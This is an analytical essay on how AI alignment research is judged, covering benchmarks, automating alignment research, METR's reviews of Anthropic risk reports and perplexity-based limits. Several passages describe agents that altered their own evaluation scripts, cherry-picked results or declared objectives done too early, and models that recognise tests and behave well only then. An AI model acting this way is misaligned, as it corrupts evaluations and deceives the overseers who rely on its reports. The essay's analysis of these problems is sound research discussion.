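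Later systems have had the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues gave their agents more freedom in early trials, some drifted away from the goal, selected favourable results or altered the scripts that evaluated them. The final version restricts what each agent can touch. The last row of their table shows that an easy objective can also stall a search that follows the rules. The starting solver could already handle puzzles with 453 variables, so a score based on puzzles with 320 left almost no room for improvement. After 62 attempts, the search had made no progress on larger puzzles.

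SAGA's agents can decide that an objective has been optimised enough, then cap it or reduce its weight. This is good engineering, since making a magnet's supply chain ever more secure is not worth weakening the magnet. But an agent could also declare a difficult objective finished too early, and the scores it reported afterwards would still look fine.

Forbidding a program from lowering its standards could block some of the best changes of standard, because they can look the same as lowering them. When Newton's followers stopped requiring a contact mechanism for gravity, Leibniz could reasonably have said that they had dropped the one test their theory failed. But the theory still had to predict the positions of the planets, and nobody could make that test easier by changing their mind. A program's new objective likewise deserves more trust if the results also do well on tests that the program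 neither chose nor could alter. Relying on such tests will sometimes mean rejecting a good new standard that has no other evidence to support it yet.

Lenat's protected code worked on this principle, but he knew what to protect only after examining the heuristic H59, whose worth of 999 had made him curious. If H59 had added its name to only one discovery in five and settled at a worth of 600, he might have thought it was a decent rule and left it running.

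## AI alignment research without an agreed test of success

Lenat could see that H59 was worthless as soon as he worked out what it did. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, can seldom judge success or failure so clearly. They can count how many dangerous requests a chatbot refuses, but they disagree about what a fully aligned system would be. A system could pass all their tests and still fail in a way nobody has thought of.

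In *Position*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that the way machine-learning researchers choose ideas suits the field's old goals better than this one. They presented the paper at ICML, one of the field's main conferences. The twelve authors include Joel Lehman, who helped invent novelty search; Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

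### Two questions about machines

For most of the field's history, AI researchers asked whether machines can behave intelligently. Lotfi and colleagues think these researchers made fast progress because they didn't wait to settle what intelligence is. They measured what systems could do with benchmarks, which are shared tasks scored in a common way. For example, whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is evaluating the system.

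Researchers increasingly ask whether machines can behave intelligently while also being aligned, interpretable (people can understand how they work) and safe. Lotfi and colleagues hold that people cannot derive the standard for this from the task itself, so they have to work it out by deliberation. Some added requirements remain easy to test, such as low energy use, which a meter can measure.

Their evidence is that experts have several conflicting ideas of alignment, no settled account of interpretability, and criteria of fairness that contradict one another. Alexandra Chouldechova demonstrated the conflict over fairness in 2017 for programs that predict which defendants will reoffend. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another. In each group, a program flags 80 per cent of the people who will reoffend, and 80 per cent of the people it flags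 do reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in the first group, ten of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, four of them wrongly. Those wrongly flagged are 20 per cent of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend, but only 5 per cent of the 80 in the second. If the groups reoffend at different rates, and the program flags some people rightly and others wrongly, no adjustment can make all three percentages the same for both groups.

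This makes it hard to write a benchmark, but it is a different problem from a missing standard, because anyone can state and compute each of the three criteria. The argument is about which to give up. It resembles the disagreements Kuhn described, in which scientists share values but weigh them differently. Lotfi and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the concepts needed to measure alignment may not exist yet. They naturally cannot give an example, and admit they don't know what the missing discovery would look like.

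They also draw the line between the two questions too sharply. Whether an agent deleted files its user had told it to keep is as factual as whether there is a bird in the photograph. Much of what people want from a safe system is factual in this way, though a list of such facts may never cover everything they want.

### The tax on unexpected uses

Lotfi and colleagues' main concern is exaptation in research. An idea can find a second use only if somebody keeps it until then. They argue that benchmarks tax exaptation because, when one kind of score decides who gets published and funded, ideas that score badly have nowhere to wait. A new method also has to compete with an old one that people have spent years tuning. They give three main examples:

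- Backpropagation works out how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, and it now trains nearly all such networks. Seppo Linnainmaa set out the mathematics in 1970, in a Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors. Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks in 1974 while trying to forecast politics, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986.
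- The LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, is a network that can remember things over long sequences. Other researchers moved to a method called support vector machines, which did better on the benchmarks of the time, and for a decade the paper gathered citations slowly. LSTMs later powered voice assistants.
- Generative adversarial networks are pairs of networks, one of which makes fake images while the other tries to detect them. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced them in 2014 without claiming that their images beat those of existing methods. One reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough for the conference, which accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited in the field.

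The examples support the general point about patience better than the point about benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues date the rise of benchmarks in AI to 1987, a year after backpropagation became popular. Backpropagation had spread slowly because it began in other fields. The paper on adversarial networks passed review despite modest results. The LSTM fits best, since it looked weak by the scores of its day but eventually succeeded by recognising speech more accurately, which researchers already valued in 1997. In most of these cases, the existing score was misleading. If alignment needs a standard that nobody has stated, a closer precedent would be physicists giving up their rule against unobservable things.

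### The success of benchmarks and the ideas nobody saw

One objection that Lotfi and colleagues address is that benchmarks have worked, since a field that relied on them produced AlphaFold, GPT-4 and today's image generators. They reply that benchmarks can only select from ideas that somebody has already had. A few researchers kept working on neural networks through two long periods when most of the field and its funders had lost interest, and only later did the networks do well on benchmarks. They also argue that the success of benchmarks in improving capabilities is no evidence that they will work for alignment, because decades of use have shown that systems with better capability scores are more useful, but nobody has shown that better safety scores go with safer systems.

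The historical half of this answer is fair but one-sided, because benchmarks have also helped produce ideas that other fields could use. Lotfi and colleagues credit translation researchers with the attention mechanism, which lets a network give different weights to different parts of a sentence. Those researchers tested it on a standard translation benchmark when they introduced it in 2014, and AlphaFold's designers later adapted it. This suggests that a field needs many communities with different benchmarks, which is compatible with the paper's proposals but not with blaming benchmarks themselves.

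Researchers could check whether models with better safety scores cause fewer incidents in use. That would validate the scores for harms people already know how to count, but it would miss any they have not yet recognised.

A second objection is that nobody can observe lost ideas, so no evidence could refute the claim that the tax exists. Lotfi and colleagues concede that they cannot point to a particular loss. They compare themselves to conservationists, who protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. They also cite a study of AI papers that found the range of topics had stopped growing, though they accept that industry, computing costs and agreement on what works all contribute to this.

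The comparison with conservation is weak because an extinct species does not evolve again, whereas several people arrived at parts of backpropagation independently. If researchers often rediscover good ideas, the tax causes delay more than permanent loss. Delay could still be very harmful in alignment, where people may need the idea before a particular system is built. But such a deadline would also make it more harmful to spend limited funds poorly. Lotfi and colleagues say that if they are wrong, the result is "some inefficiency", which seems to understate the harm if the money would otherwise have gone to safety work that was about to succeed.

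### Parallel scores, protected venues and lotteries

They want to keep benchmarks but stop them from being the only route to acceptance. Their first proposal is for conferences to score papers in several ways at once and take the best from each ranking. Suppose a conference has room for two of these four papers:

| Paper | Benchmark score | Novelty score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
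| X | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Z | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |

Selecting papers by average score takes X and Y, while selecting the best paper on each score takes W and Z. The second method admits the unusual paper but leaves out the best all-round one. A conference could avoid this by reserving some places for each method. But parallel scores, like the cells in MAP-Elites, protect only the kinds of merit that somebody has thought to score.

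Lotfi and colleagues also want venues, funding and career rewards for work that does badly on the usual measures. Such work would still have to be excellent in some respect, such as rigour or conceptual clarity, and the protection would be temporary. They accept that nobody can reliably tell a paper that will be recognised late from one that deserves its neglect, so some of the money would go to failures.

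The lottery would apply only to papers that meet a basic standard and that reviewers consider about equally good. This is partly because averaging reviewers' marks reduces only their independent errors. With ten reviewers, it cuts the typical independent error to about a third, but it does not reduce an error they share because they all rely on the same shortcut, such as looking for a benchmark gain. Drawing lots at least stops that shared error from deciding the closest cases. Some research funders already use lotteries in this way.

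A lottery would also provide some evidence about the ideas nobody sees. If a conference accepts 200 of 400 borderline papers at random, the accepted and rejected papers should be alike on average. Researchers could follow both groups for ten years and measure how much rejection reduced the later use of an idea. This would be better evidence than an analogy with species, although it would cover only borderline papers and researchers would still be judging them by the standards of ten years' time.

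### Whether checking is easier than producing

Many alignment researchers hope to hand much of their work to AI systems. In 2022, OpenAI's alignment team argued that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially with help from AI, so people could gradually move from doing the research to reviewing it. Intellectual work is often easier to evaluate than to produce. For example, a reader can spot a flaw in an experiment she could not have designed. A second AI system can also look for flaws, so the human reviewer only has to decide whether a particular criticism is right.

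Some work, however, is harder to check than to produce. A programmer can write a login page in an afternoon, but showing that it is secure requires ruling out every way of breaking in. Showing that an AI system is safe likewise requires ruling out serious failures in every situation the system meets. A verifier such as Lean could check a proof of this, but a person would still have to decide whether the proof's definition of "safe" was right.

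In a 2025 essay, *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that the answer depends on the type of research. Some alignment research is empirical, such as training a model to have a hidden goal and seeing whether a new tool finds it. Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate this work roughly as they evaluate other sciences. Other alignment research is conceptual, such as working out new ways an AI system could become dangerous, or judging whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe. Conceptual work is harder to evaluate because experiments give less feedback and human experts still disagree about the quality of one another's arguments.

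He suggests automating the empirical work first. That work could produce better ways to inspect a model's reasoning and detect sabotage, which people could then use to decide how far to trust its conceptual work. They would evaluate the process that produced an argument as well as the argument itself.

This order seems sensible, but it works best against a model that deliberately hides what it knows and helps less with an honest model that has poor judgement. Reviewers could test a model's judgement on old questions whose answers they know, but they would have to decide whether those questions were enough like the new ones, which is itself a conceptual matter. The two types of research are also hard to keep apart. If a tool finds 95 of 100 hidden goals that researchers planted, the score is clear, but it doesn't show whether a goal that arose by itself would be as easy to find.

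Tests from 2026 suggest that the difference matters for current models too. When METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some hard software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. On a more open-ended research task, though, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. That is only one task, and the model's successor may do better. METR's September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) included another open-ended research task and a benchmark of conceptual argument. Such a benchmark can show whether a model argues well by the standards of the people who set it, but it would be much less informative about an argument that those people would wrongly reject.

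### A report that could not rule out misalignment

Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about whether a safety argument is good enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the case about misalignment into a series of claims. One is that models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Four kinds of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how the current models were trained, and tests of the models themselves.

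In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions.

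A standard for catastrophic misalignment already exists here, since both organisations would call a model misaligned if it secretly sabotaged its developer's safety work. But such misalignment is hard to measure. If a model misbehaved in one task out of 100,000, 10,000 tests would have a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. With 300,000 tests the chance would fall to 5 per cent, so more testing would solve the problem. But if the model recognised tests and behaved well in all of them, no number of tests would distinguish it from an aligned model. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

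This possibility also affects how strong the four kinds of evidence are together. Suppose each alone would reduce the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three. If they are independent, together they reduce the odds by a factor of 81. If all four could fail for the same reason, such as the model always recognising when it was being tested, the reduction might be little more than threefold.

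The two organisations lack a shared rule for how much evidence is enough. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think Anthropic's report established it. For instance, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". These were faults by ordinary standards of evidence, and Anthropic could correct them.

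By November, ordinary standards were no longer enough. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Better data can show how fast research is going, but people still have to decide how to weigh each kind of evidence, and nobody has yet proposed a rule for this that both organisations accept.

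### Perplexity as a limit

The dispute over perplexity begins with a quantity that developers can measure precisely. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it in November as a shared measure of AI progress. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Before a language model learns to follow instructions, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Its loss is the average of

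−ln(probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next)

A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 90 per cent has a loss of 0.11. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on private code that OpenAI kept out of training, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. The corresponding perplexities are 2.7 and 2.1, equivalent to guessing among nearly three equally likely fragments and between about two.

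Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises them. Loss misses whatever a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. And a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The report gives these figures for OpenAI models, with their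 scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are more than 15 points apart on the capability index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but a lower index than o1 or o3. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. A limit based on loss alone would have reflected almost none of that progress.

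In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov used 19 models with public weights to estimate how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. He calculated that capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year on an index from the research group Epoch AI, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. He adds that a company might evade a cap with, for example, a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, however capable it is.

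These are familiar faults of a known proxy. Everyone in the dispute wants to limit what models can do, and perplexity is only a convenient way to estimate that. Kaplan proposes adding measures of general capability, of how well a model can evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A rough measure can be good enough to guide research but not to enforce a limit. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes a similar division over benchmarks. Academics treated them as suitable for tracking research, while people in product and policy work often judged them inadequate for important decisions.

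Part of the standard is arguably missing as well. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing scale measures general capability in equal units. On an index built like an IQ test, a rise from 115 to 130 may not be the same improvement as one from 85 to 100. This matters for forecasting but less for setting a limit, which requires only an ordering of models and a cutoff. But even the ordering is uncertain, because loss ranks GPT-4.5 ahead of o3 and Anthropic's index ranks it behind. To choose between these measures, people would have to say which capabilities worry them, and most could name some, such as evading a monitor.

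The milestone for understanding and monitoring is harder to define. Companies can partly measure monitoring by planting violations and counting how many a monitor catches. Lotfi and colleagues found no settled definition of interpretability, and understanding has the same problem. Two companies could agree on a maximum loss, measure it correctly and still disagree about whether either understood its models well enough to exceed that maximum.
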